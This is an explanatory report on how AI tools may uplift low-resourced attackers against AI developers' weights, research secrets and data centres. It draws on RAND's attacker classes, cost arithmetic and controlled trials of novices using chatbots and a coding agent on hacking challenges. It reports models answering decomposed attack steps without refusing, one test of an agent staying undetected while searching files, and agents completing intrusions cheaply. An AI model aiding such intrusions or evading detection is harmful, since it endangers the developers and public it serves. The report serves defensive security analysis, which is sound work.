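# How AI helps less-resourced attackers, and what that means for protecting advanced AI systems

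## What is the claim, and who counts as a less-resourced attacker?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have assets that other people may want to steal or damage. The best known are model weights, the numbers a model learns in training; anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The companies also have research secrets, the systems they use to train new models, and data centres full of expensive chips. Breaking into a well-defended network to reach these assets has usually taken skilled people, a lot of time and some money, so few attackers could seriously try. AI models can now write software, look for flaws in it and operate other programs. People who lack skill, staff or time may therefore be able to use a model to make up for some of what they lack, and may then attack the companies that build such models.

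In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), written for the US think tank Institute for Progress, Sella Nevo argues that American AI systems face threats from state hackers and also from "less-resourced adversaries that will be increasingly empowered by AI models themselves". He wants a national programme to protect the country's strategic AI assets from theft, malicious modification and sabotage. A less-resourced attacker is a person or small group without the staff, money, skills or infrastructure of a state agency or a large criminal syndicate.

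Nevo spends most of the essay on states. Less-resourced attackers get a clause in the summary, and the nearest thing to an argument for that clause comes later, where he reasons that attackers can pick up a new AI tool quickly and point it at flaws that already exist, while defenders often have to evaluate the tool, get approval and coordinate before they use it on critical systems. That is plausible, but it concerns attackers in general, and it would hold just as well if states gained the most. The claim about weak attackers needs four things to be true:

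1. AI raises what weak attackers can do.
2. That help becomes widely available.
3. AI assets are valuable targets, and they lie within such attackers' reach.
4. AI developers designed their present protection for weaker opponents than the ones they will face.

The effect in the first premise is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with access to AI than the same attacker would without it. Even large uplift would matter little if only a few vetted people could get it, so availability needs its own evidence. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) often run them on servers they control. They can train these models to refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run and alter. A person who downloads one avoids the monitoring and bans,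 and can try to train the refusals away.

It is easier to show that AI assets are valuable than that a weak attacker can reach them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo and five co-authors from the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those training costs but would still need computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. The study also identifies at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Such a leak shows that weights can get out, but a break-in by a poorly funded outsider would be stronger evidence that weak attackers can reach them.

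On current protection, Nevo pointed in 2025 to Google DeepMind's published plan, which for some dangerous models aimed only to stop opportunistic professionals and left out criminal syndicates and insiders. Whether protection is adequate depends on the attacker. If AI helped defenders as much as it helped weak attackers, a company's existing plan could keep it safe enough, even if the other three premises were true.

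### How an intrusion proceeds

*What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a British guidance leaflet, divides most attacks into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and "affect", in which the attacker carries out their aim. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK, which sorts attackers' behaviour by their goal at each step. The version that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reproduces has fourteen goals, from gathering information to destroying data. In April 2026, MITRE split the goal of evading defences into two, stealth and impairing defences (*Updates*, 2026). A newcomer can simply think of an intruder who finds a target, gets in, moves through the network, and then takes or damages something.

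Finding a target means learning which of a company's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run, who works there and what those people have posted in public. Most of this is reading and sorting, which takes many hours but little ingenuity. The hours multiply if the attacker wants to look over a thousand companies instead of one.

To get into a system, an attacker needs a vulnerability, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) classes as a flaw, a feature or user error. A flaw is a mistake in the software, and exploiting a known one takes very different work from exploiting an unknown one. A known vulnerability has already been published, usually with a fix, so the attacker can often start from other people's published work but needs a machine whose owner has not installed the fix. A zero-day is a flaw that defenders do not yet know about, so the attacker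 has to find something the software's makers missed and then make an attack on it work reliably. A feature is a legitimate function that an attacker can misuse. User error includes choosing a weak password or believing a false message. Deceiving people with such messages, known as social engineering, takes fluent writing and some knowledge of the victim, but hardly any programming.

The first machine an intruder reaches is rarely the one that matters. From there they have to work out where they are, gain more permissions, collect passwords and move between machines without setting off an alarm. About half of the goals in MITRE's list fall within this stage. It has been a job for experienced people, because every network is different and the plan has to change with what the intruder finds. For the same reason, a chatbot that answers questions helps less here than an AI agent, a model that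 plans and carries out a series of actions using software tools with little human direction.

How hard the last stage is depends on the asset. Frontier weights run to terabytes (RAND, 2024), so a defender has a fair chance of noticing somebody copying them. Research secrets are much smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the study of weights, points out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can carry some of them. Crude sabotage may need little beyond access, but altering a model without anybody noticing would take a good understanding of how its builders train and test it. Whatever the asset, the defender is already at a disadvantage by this stage because, according to the British leaflet, an attacker with full access is much harder to detect and remove.

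Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a real campaign typically chains several techniques together. This matters particularly for weak attackers. Someone who can write convincing false messages but cannot find their way around an unfamiliar network gains initial access and gets no further. An AI helper that was merely competent at the missing step could turn a failed attempt into a complete one, even if it did nothing that would impress an expert.

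### Five classes of operation

To compare attackers, RAND defines five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The table uses RAND's own terms, and its last column shows how confident RAND is that a system at each level can withstand an operation of the matching class.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure | Prior access to the target | Matching level |
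|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1**: amateur attempts | A single individual with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No preexisting infrastructure | None | SL1: "can likely thwart" |
| **OC2**: professional opportunistic efforts | A single individual, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Preexisting personal cyber infrastructure | None | SL2: "can likely thwart most" |
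| **OC3**: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten individuals, experienced professionals in information security | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major preexisting cyberattack infrastructure | None for outside groups; significant for insiders | SL3: "can likely thwart" |
| **OC4**: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 individuals with experience in a variety of relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover | None stated | SL4: "can likely thwart most" |
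| **OC5**: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 individuals, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover | Access developed over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

RAND defines each class by its description and treats the name as an example. The classes apply to operations rather than people. The same hacking group might run an OC3 operation against a bank it has studied for months and an OC2 operation against everyone else, and an experienced hacker who launches completely untargeted attacks counts as OC1 while doing so. Each class is defined by comparison, so an operation is OC3 if it is about as capable as what ten experienced professionals could manage in several months, whoever runs it. One person with a good enough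 AI agent could therefore mount an OC3 operation alone. In these terms, uplift is a move from one class to a higher one.

The step from OC2 to OC3 is much larger than the step from OC1 to OC2. Between OC1 and OC2, the budget grows tenfold and the work goes from days to weeks, but one person still does it. Between OC2 and OC3, the budget grows a hundredfold, and ten people working for three to six months put in roughly two and a half to five years of professional labour. If AI can replace labour, it would matter most at this step, but it would not directly supply money or infrastructure. RAND gives $500,000 as an example estimate of the cost of buying or developing a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser, which is fifty times the entire OC2 budget and half the OC3 budget. A state that maintains a stock of such tools can reuse them, so each operation costs it far less.

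This report is mainly concerned with OC1 to OC3. OC1 and OC2 are less-resourced by any definition. OC3 includes both well-known criminal groups, which are not short of money, and disgruntled employees, who have much less expertise and money but already have inside access. RAND groups them together because robust defence against either costs about the same. OC3 matters for weak attackers because a lone hacker or small group would reach it if AI did the work of the colleagues they lack. OC4 is also relevant as the next step up, a class of operation that the leading cyber nations can each run more than a hundred times a year.

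### Why cyberattack

For the 2024 study RAND interviewed 32 experts and combined their opinions into scores for how likely a single operation of each class is to succeed with a given technique. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80 percent. The imagined victim is an average technology company with only basic security. A selection gives an idea of where skill and resources have counted:

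| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known vulnerability that has a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access once inside | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

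These are rounded judgements from 2024, useful mainly as a rough baseline. RAND warned that some could change substantially, and marked social engineering as one of the techniques that might change very fast. By these estimates, an amateur has about an even chance of exploiting an unpatched machine or deceiving an employee, and a lower chance of expanding access afterwards. Among the digital techniques in the table, OC3's advantage over an amateur is largest for zero-days and moving through the network, so those are the places to look for uplift.

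A low score describes the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so the risk from many attempts can be higher. If an operation has a 10 percent chance of success, it scores a 1. But if ten groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Real attempts on one company are not independent, because a defence that stops the first will often stop the rest, so the true figure would be lower. The risk still grows with more attempts, and AI could reduce the money and effort each one takes.

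The last two rows show why the argument centres on cyberattacks. A person with $10,000 and no contacts in the company has little hope of bribing a researcher or walking into a data centre, but can send a message or probe a server from another continent for almost no money, and try again the next day. The network is the most direct route to an AI developer for a distant, poorly funded attacker, and it is also where a model that works in text and code can help the most.

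Attackers also have other ways in, especially to research secrets. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in 2025 ranked human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, above every other category of threat to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. They also judged several routes feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, social engineering and former employees. These routes work mostly because of the defender's mistakes and require little technical skill, so an amateur without any AI already has some chance against a careless company.

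## How can AI make up for missing skill, staff, time and money?

An intrusion usually stalls at the step the attacker is worst at, so a model helps most there. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) presents a method built for Google DeepMind around this idea. It distinguishes two kinds of help. Capability uplift gives people skills they lacked, so more of them can launch sophisticated attacks, as when a beginner completes a first intrusion with a model's help. Throughput uplift lets attackers do more of what they can already do, and faster, as when a competent criminal goes from attacking five companies a month to fifty.

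The DeepMind team looks in typical attacks for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers struggle to advance and defenders have a better chance of stopping them. For each stage, they consider how much time, labour and specialist knowledge human attackers have needed, and how hard it has been to repeat against many targets. Making an already easy stage easier changes little. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* (2026) similarly argues that AI can change the economics of an attack without carrying out all of it, as long as it speeds up the steps that used to need a specialist. Irregular sells security evaluations of AI models and so has an interest in the threat being serious, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it.

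### What a model can supply

The simplest way AI helps is by answering questions. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, note that a model can guide a user through setting up servers, surveying a target and starting to use a standard hacking toolkit, work that used to require some knowledge of computer science. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, focused on the small questions an intruder asks partway through a job. They put 100 of these to three leading models of the time, without mentioning the malicious purpose. The models complied with at least 90 percent of the requests, and their answers were correct between 33 and 55 percent of the time. Refusal training blocked few of the requests, because most could have come from an ordinary system administrator. The accuracy figures are old, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda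 expected them to rise. But a beginner still has to know what to ask, and cannot easily tell which answers are wrong.

An agent that writes code gets around part of this problem. With a chatbot, the user has to run the script, make sense of any error message and report it back. An agent runs the script itself, reads the error and changes the code until it works, so wrong answers are much less of an obstacle. The user still has to judge whether working code does the right thing. Beginners could also already use ready-made scripts, so an agent's uplift is only its gain over those. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground forums, found that low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with the scripts circulating there.

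No script can replace a colleague who reads and adapts. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of trained people has limited the number of attacks far more than any shortage of vulnerable companies. Attackers have therefore had to choose between studying one valuable victim closely and hitting a great many with the same crude attack. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a choice between depth and breadth. Copies of an AI agent can work on many victims at once and treat each one differently. Carlini and colleagues tried this on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, with just under 70 percent of its hits correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95 percent correct, and also found personal secrets that no search for a fixed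 pattern would catch. The scan cost $1.50 and the cheapest models cost between $60 and $100, which is still very little for reading half a million emails. An intruder who reached an AI company's files without knowing which ones mattered could use a model in the same way.

Agents can also keep trying after a step fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intrusion takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It completes all ten in only about 35 percent of runs (0.9¹⁰). If it can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole intrusion about 90 percent. A modest ability to recover from mistakes can therefore matter more than a large improvement in skill. But the agent has to notice the failure and try something else. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, it sometimes got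 stuck trying slight variations on one approach, and it solved 12 of 50 challenges. That model is long out of date, so the score is weak evidence about current agents.

Speed matters most after somebody publishes a software flaw. A description of the flaw, or the code of the fix, tells an attacker where to look, but turning that into a working attack has taken skilled work, and defenders have relied on the delay. Apache, which maintains a widely used web software package, announced a serious flaw in it on 6 March 2017. Attackers began using the flaw against the credit agency Equifax on 13 May, after the company had fixed most of its systems but missed one. Murphy and Stone expect AI to shorten this interval sharply. In 2025 they cited tests in which models, given a vulnerable system's location and a general description of the flaw, sometimes broke in unaided. They also cite a British government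 survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. A two-week delay that is reasonably safe when attackers need two months would leave a company badly exposed if they needed only a day.

Writing convincing messages is the most familiar way AI helps attackers, and perhaps the easiest to overrate. A model lets an attacker write fluently in a language they do not speak. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no sign of a surge in phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) in the year after ChatGPT's release. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in 2023, and an industry group's count fell suddenly after a provider of free web addresses shut down. The supply of cheap addresses seems to have limited phishing more than the quality of the writing did, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that slow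 adoption of AI could also explain the figures. An attack on an AI company takes a different skill, because the attacker needs to fool one particular engineer. That means learning who the engineer works with and how those colleagues write. Models can do much of the reading this requires, so they may help more with such an attack than the figures for mass phishing suggest.

### When an attack pays

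For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worth trying on average when

p × g > c

where p is the chance of success, g is the gain if it succeeds and c is the cost of trying. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses essentially the same sum and makes p depend on what both the attacker and the defender spend. AI can lower c by replacing paid labour. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2024 estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI did the tasks it could complete at about one-thirtieth of the cost of human labour.

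The table shows what a fall in c does. All the numbers are invented, and p is 10 percent throughout.

| Invented target | Gain (g) | p × g | Pays at c = $10,000? | Pays at c = $2,000? | Pays at c = $500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $500,000 | $50,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medium company | $50,000 | $5,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small company | $10,000 | $1,000 | No | No | Yes |

Small companies were safe because nobody could make a profit from attacking them. Irregular calls this old situation "attacker scarcity" and gives the example of a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion only because experts have better uses for their time. At $500 an attempt, somebody can profit from attacking such a company, even though it is no easier to break into than before.

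Carlini and colleagues add the cost of finding a flaw and building a tool to exploit it, which an attacker pays before any attempt. The attacker has to recover this cost from all the victims combined, which has favoured attacks on very popular software. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so the smaller program was rarely worth attacking. It may become worth attacking if a model can find simple flaws cheaply.

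An AI developer is at the other end of the scale. Suppose stolen weights were worth $10 million to a thief and an attempt cost $10,000 (both numbers are again invented). The attempt would pay on average at any chance of success above 0.1 percent. Weak attackers have therefore probably stayed away because they had almost no chance of succeeding, and no obvious way to make money from the weights if they did, rather than because of the cost. This makes capability uplift, which raises p, the greater worry for the developer itself. Throughput uplift would affect it more indirectly, for instance through attacks on small suppliers that have access to its systems and that attackers used to ignore.

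This calculation leaves out attackers who are not after money. Someone who wants to sabotage a training run out of conviction or spite may accept a loss that no criminal business would, and a lower c lets them afford the attempt.

### Many attempts

The earlier calculation for ten independent groups works for any number of independent attempts. If each of n attempts has a chance p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a hundred attempts at 1 percent each, that is about 63 percent, so cheap, unreliable agents would be very dangerous if their attempts were independent. Attempts on one company are not independent, so the real probability can be much lower.

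In another invented case, one company in ten has a weakness that the agent can exploit. Each attempt works 10 percent of the time against those companies and never against the others, so the average chance is still 1 percent. An attacker who makes one attempt on each of a hundred random companies still has about a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one. An attacker who makes all hundred attempts on a single random company has only about a 10 percent chance, because nine times out of ten the company lacks the weakness and every attempt fails.

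Researchers who let language models try problems repeatedly see a similar effect. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the chance of every attempt failing on a single problem drops exponentially with more attempts, while the average success rate over problems of unequal difficulty improves much more slowly. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives that average as 1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ], where p is the chance that one attempt solves a given problem, n is the number of attempts, and E is the average over problems. For an attacker, repetition works best when any victim will do, and much less well against one particular company with good defences.

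Network segmentation, the division of a network into parts with tightly controlled links between them, could defeat every attempt at once. Experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) said that AI could not overcome this barrier at any level of capability, provided the segmentation works as intended. A single wrong setting would give an AI agent that keeps trying a weakness to find.

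Failed attempts also alert defenders. Carlini and colleagues argue that if 10 percent of attempts fail because the model has imagined a flaw that does not exist, the attacker loses only 10 percent of the value. That is right for an attacker working through thousands of unrelated targets. Against a single watchful company, a failure may lead the defenders to close the route the next attempt would have used, so later attempts become less likely to succeed. How much less likely depends on whether the defenders connect one failure with another. In a mathematical model in *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), an attacker gains nothing from having more places to attack if warning signs in each place fully inform detection in all the others. If defenders share no warning signs and have to spread their effort over more and more places, the protection of each place falls towards zero. These results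 are theoretical and not based on measurements. Irregular also expects large numbers of AI-generated attempts to overwhelm the human analysts who sort the alerts, which would make it harder to share warnings.

### What AI does not supply directly

Bribery and physical entry remain hard for a weak attacker. A model can help find a disgruntled employee and write to them, but it doesn't supply the money for a bribe or give the employee a reason to trust a stranger. Even in remote attacks, attackers still need access to the target, confirmation that the attack works, and operational judgement, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI threats to critical infrastructure.

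Criminals also have to turn a successful break-in into money they can spend. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) separates the chance that a victim clicks on a link from the chance that the click produces any revenue. Better writing raises the chance of a click but may not make the click more likely to produce revenue. Hughes and colleagues describe administration, customer management and cashing out as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. In forum posts up to December 2025, they found no market for AI services to automate cashing out. Someone who stole an AI model would face a less familiar version of this problem, because there is no established black market with a known price for stolen models.

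Patience and secrecy are harder to classify. An agent does not get bored, but staying hidden for months depends on doing very little and knowing when an action would look odd to defenders. In DeepMind's 2025 tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash searched a large file system unnoticed in 50 percent of attempts when it could see how the detection method worked, and in 5 percent when it could not. A newer agent would presumably do better in both conditions, but real intruders usually cannot see how the detection works. They also get less feedback than programmers, because a failed command produces an error message, while a defender who notices an intruder may deliberately give no sign of it.

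The risk of prison also belongs in c, and Murphy and Stone think it has deterred more attacks than profit alone would predict. They predict that AI will weaken this deterrent, because investigators identify attackers partly by reused code, working hours and other human habits that an AI agent need not share. But an attacker who rents a model from a company leaves a new trail in that company's records.

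### Capability and operational advantage

Lukošiūtė and Swanda criticise most research on AI hacking on the grounds that a model's ability to do a task does not show that attackers will use it, or that they will do more harm if they do. They would also ask whether the model cuts costs, allows attacks on a larger scale, is easy for unskilled people to use and helps evade defences. They point to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool an image classifier. Researchers have written thousands of papers on these in a decade, but there are hardly any documented cases of criminals doing harm with the sophisticated versions. By the same reasoning, they judged the chat assistants in their own test to be only a moderate risk, despite the high rate of compliance, because the assistants sped up people who already had some knowledge but did not let complete novices carry out whole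 attacks or let anyone operate on a dramatically larger scale.

The general point still holds, but the conclusion about chat assistants does not apply to agents. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they would worry more if open-weight models without safety training became much more accurate, if somebody released tools that automated the work after a break-in, or if agents stopped needing custom software and "immense skill" to set up. The last of these has largely happened. Anyone can now subscribe to a coding agent that writes, runs and repairs programs, and Hughes and colleagues saw members of criminal forums take up Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers from January 2026. Models have also become more capable. Irregular describes a model solving an expert-level task that required finding and exploiting a flaw in a non-standard digital signature scheme, the sort of work that was until recently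 at the limit of what models could do.

Still, the forums give the objection considerable support. Hughes and colleagues followed them until July 2026. Beginners were still complaining that they could not get anything useful out of the tools without expertise, and people who had finished an AI-assisted project often could not make money from it. Forum members who discussed agents mostly used them for dull administrative work. This use may matter more than it sounds, because the study identifies such work as one of the barriers.

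The forums are limited evidence because someone with a profitable method has little reason to advertise it, and the study leaves out organised crime groups and states. The researchers reply that they would expect to see more evidence if the gains were large, since successful users would gain status and customers by showing off. That argument is persuasive for criminals who sell tools to other criminals, but much less so for a small group with one target.

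*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) offers another reply to the objection. It predicts that attackers, though they may distrust unreliable agents, will adopt them once costs fall far enough. Phishing kits and other attack tools were unreliable at first and still made money, and an agent that does only part of the work can change what an attack costs. This fits the arithmetic above for attackers who will take any victim. To help a weak attacker get into one well-defended company, the agent would also have to raise p. Measuring that increase requires comparing similar people working on the same task with and without AI, because it can't be determined from a model's score on a hacking test or from a forum thread.

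## What happened when novices were given AI in controlled tests?

RAND ran a randomised controlled trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. Half, chosen at random, could use AI, and the other half, the control group, could not. Random assignment should spread differences such as keenness and technical skill roughly evenly over both halves. If people had chosen for themselves whether to use AI, those differences could have been mistaken for the effect of the AI.

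AISI was interested in attackers below expert level, so RAND recruited people in several skill tiers, from novices to technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden token. They covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and they formed three attack chains, each with a series of questions that took the participant through an attack from start to finish. Participants had eight hours. Those with AI used leading 2025 models as chatbots: o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google.

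Nearly everybody failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The estimates for completing whole chains were mostly not statistically significant in any tier. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices finished 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was significant. The speed figures exclude everyone who failed, so if AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they lowered the AI group's average speed and the true speedup for novices was greater than 2.2 times.

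AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. The AI gave people some mixture of basic knowledge and motivation to carry on, and did less to improve their work at each later step. This still helps an attacker who would otherwise have given up in the first hour, and RAND accordingly advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. But beginners can also find help elsewhere most easily on these early questions.

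Refusals also got in the way. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and about one in five, some 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured help from models with their safeguards on, and an attacker using an equally capable model without them might have got more. How often a model refuses also depends on how the user asks. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues divided eight attack tasks into harmless-looking steps and tested ten models on them. The models rarely refused, even when they had identified the danger in a separate test.

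### What an insignificant result can rule out

A difference is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. When a difference is not significant, the true effect may be zero, or it may be real but too small for the trial to detect. The smallest effect a trial can detect depends mostly on how many people take part.

Splitting the 157 participants in half gives about 78 people per group. Suppose AI doubles the completion rate for the easiest chain from 20 percent to 40 percent (these rates are invented). Comparing the two groups would give a statistically significant result about 80 percent of the time. If only half of the participants were novices, a comparison among novices would have about 39 people per group and would miss the doubling about half the time.

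With 39 novices in each group and completion rates of 20 and 38 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 18-point gain (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) would run from about −2 to +38 points. The result would therefore be consistent with the chatbot giving no help and with it nearly tripling the number of novices who succeed. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. Novices gained 13 points more, but if there were also 39 technical participants in each group and about half of them finished, the uncertainty on that difference would be about 30 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues describe this as limited evidence of higher uplift among novices, and a stronger claim would be hard to justify.

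*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, accepting a new claim about AI's effects only if chance would produce the result less than 0.5 percent of the time. By that standard, even the comparison of 78 with 78 would miss the hypothetical doubling about half the time. The guidelines also warn that members of a control group may secretly use a model, which would narrow the gap between the groups. Small trials are common in this field. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists earlier trials that found no significant uplift, including one with eight participants.

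The RAND trial does rule out a very large effect. If chatbots in 2025 had enabled most novices to carry out a difficult attack within a day, the trial would have shown it clearly.

The trial can't rule out an effect on a small minority of novices. If 78 people with AI try a hard attack chain and all fail, the true success rate could still be close to 4 percent, because at that rate all 78 would fail about one time in twenty-five (0.96⁷⁸ ≈ 0.04). If AI raised the share of novices who can complete a hard attack from 0.1 percent to 3 percent, thirty times as many would succeed, but a trial of this size would almost certainly show no significant difference. This is a serious limitation for a study of attackers, since the people who do the damage are likely to be unusually stubborn or gifted. They also have more time than the trial's eight hours, since even the amateurs in RAND's classification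 have several days.

Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by measuring how far each one gets. Che and colleagues did this with 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code written by AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI code got 0.88 steps further on average (95 percent interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, estimated a 59 percent chance that a random person with AI code would do better than a random person without it, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The interval ran from 46 to 72 percent, so this result was not significant, probably because there were only eight tasks.

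The weaker performers in this study gained the most. On average, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain may not be due to AI. If the researchers ranked people by their scores without AI, the low scorers would include some who had just had a bad day and would have done better the next time anyway.

Getting one step further helps an attacker little if they then get stuck on the next one. The same pattern appeared in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, in which 5.2 percent of those with AI completed a sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. However, those with AI probably got a little further on the intermediate steps.

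### The retest with an agent

RAND then tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same hacking challenges without the participants (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour. Solving all of them cost less than $20 in total, against a limit of $1,000 for an amateur in the classification used. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the operator did little except deal with stuck processes.

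RAND found almost no effect in one study and complete success in the next because the studies measured different things. In the trial, a person had to carry out the attack on a chatbot's advice, and one mistake could end the attempt however good the advice was. In the retest, the agent carried out the attack itself, so the user's weaknesses hardly mattered. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) had found no evidence yet that models could complete several phases of an attack without human intervention.

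Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to several models for written and computer-based biology tasks. The novices were about four times as accurate as a control group that had only the internet, but the models often did better working alone. This is direct evidence that users can limit how much they get out of a model, and in tasks like these an agent that needed less from its user would have been more useful.

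The retest changed the model as well as the method, so it can't separate the two effects. Opus 4.6 is newer and more capable than anything the participants had, and its instructions might have been clear and accurate enough for many novices to follow. To separate the effects, RAND would have had to put one of the 2025 models into Claude Code, or give a new group of novices Opus 4.6 as a chatbot. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity, and according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the choice between Claude Code, a chat window and a direct connection to the model did not correlate with how dangerous the user was. This suggests that the interface matters less than it seems, but the comparison wasn't randomised. A skilled criminal may be dangerous with a chat window, and a beginner may use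 Claude Code for something trivial, so the finding is weak evidence of how much an agent adds to what the same person could do.

Whether the newer model or the agent software helped more makes little practical difference to an attacker today, because anyone who subscribes to a coding agent gets both. It matters more for forecasts, because if most of the benefit came from the agent software, better software could make older and weaker models dangerous too.

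The retest has larger gaps than this one:

- It had no human control group, and no novices at all. The researchers ran the agent themselves. They used simple prompts, but they knew the exercises and could tell a stuck process from a slow one. Sperisen and colleagues concede that some non-technical people may still find it daunting to install and run Claude Code, though they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because a chatbot can help with it.
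- Nobody was defending the systems. An agent that makes a lot of noise, or tries ten things that fail, pays no penalty for it in a passive exercise. AISI's tests of agents on simulated networks have mostly had the same gap, and RAND now wants tests with defenders who can detect an attack and respond.
- The targets were not new. RAND reused its old challenges, each of which contained a weakness that somebody had put there to be found. An attacker looking at a real company has no such assurance.

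RAND also reports that one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made earlier on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues sensibly take this as a warning that a company that cleans up only part of an intrusion may leave the next agent a head start. But it also means that at least one run did not begin with a clean target, so its time and cost were probably too low. This is unlikely to change the overall result, because every challenge was solved in under an hour and for so little money.

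Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That seems reasonable for systems that nobody is watching, because exploiting a known flaw is close to what the agent did in the exercises. A company with a security team would be a much harder target, and neither RAND study tested an attack on one.

### People working with agents

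The retest had no human participants, but a hacking contest called NeuroGrid did. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight each attempted at least one of its 36 challenges over 72 hours. About 73 percent of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the human-only teams. Across all participants, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, but among the top 5 percent it was only 1.69 times as high. The best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, and there were three challenges that no AI team completed.

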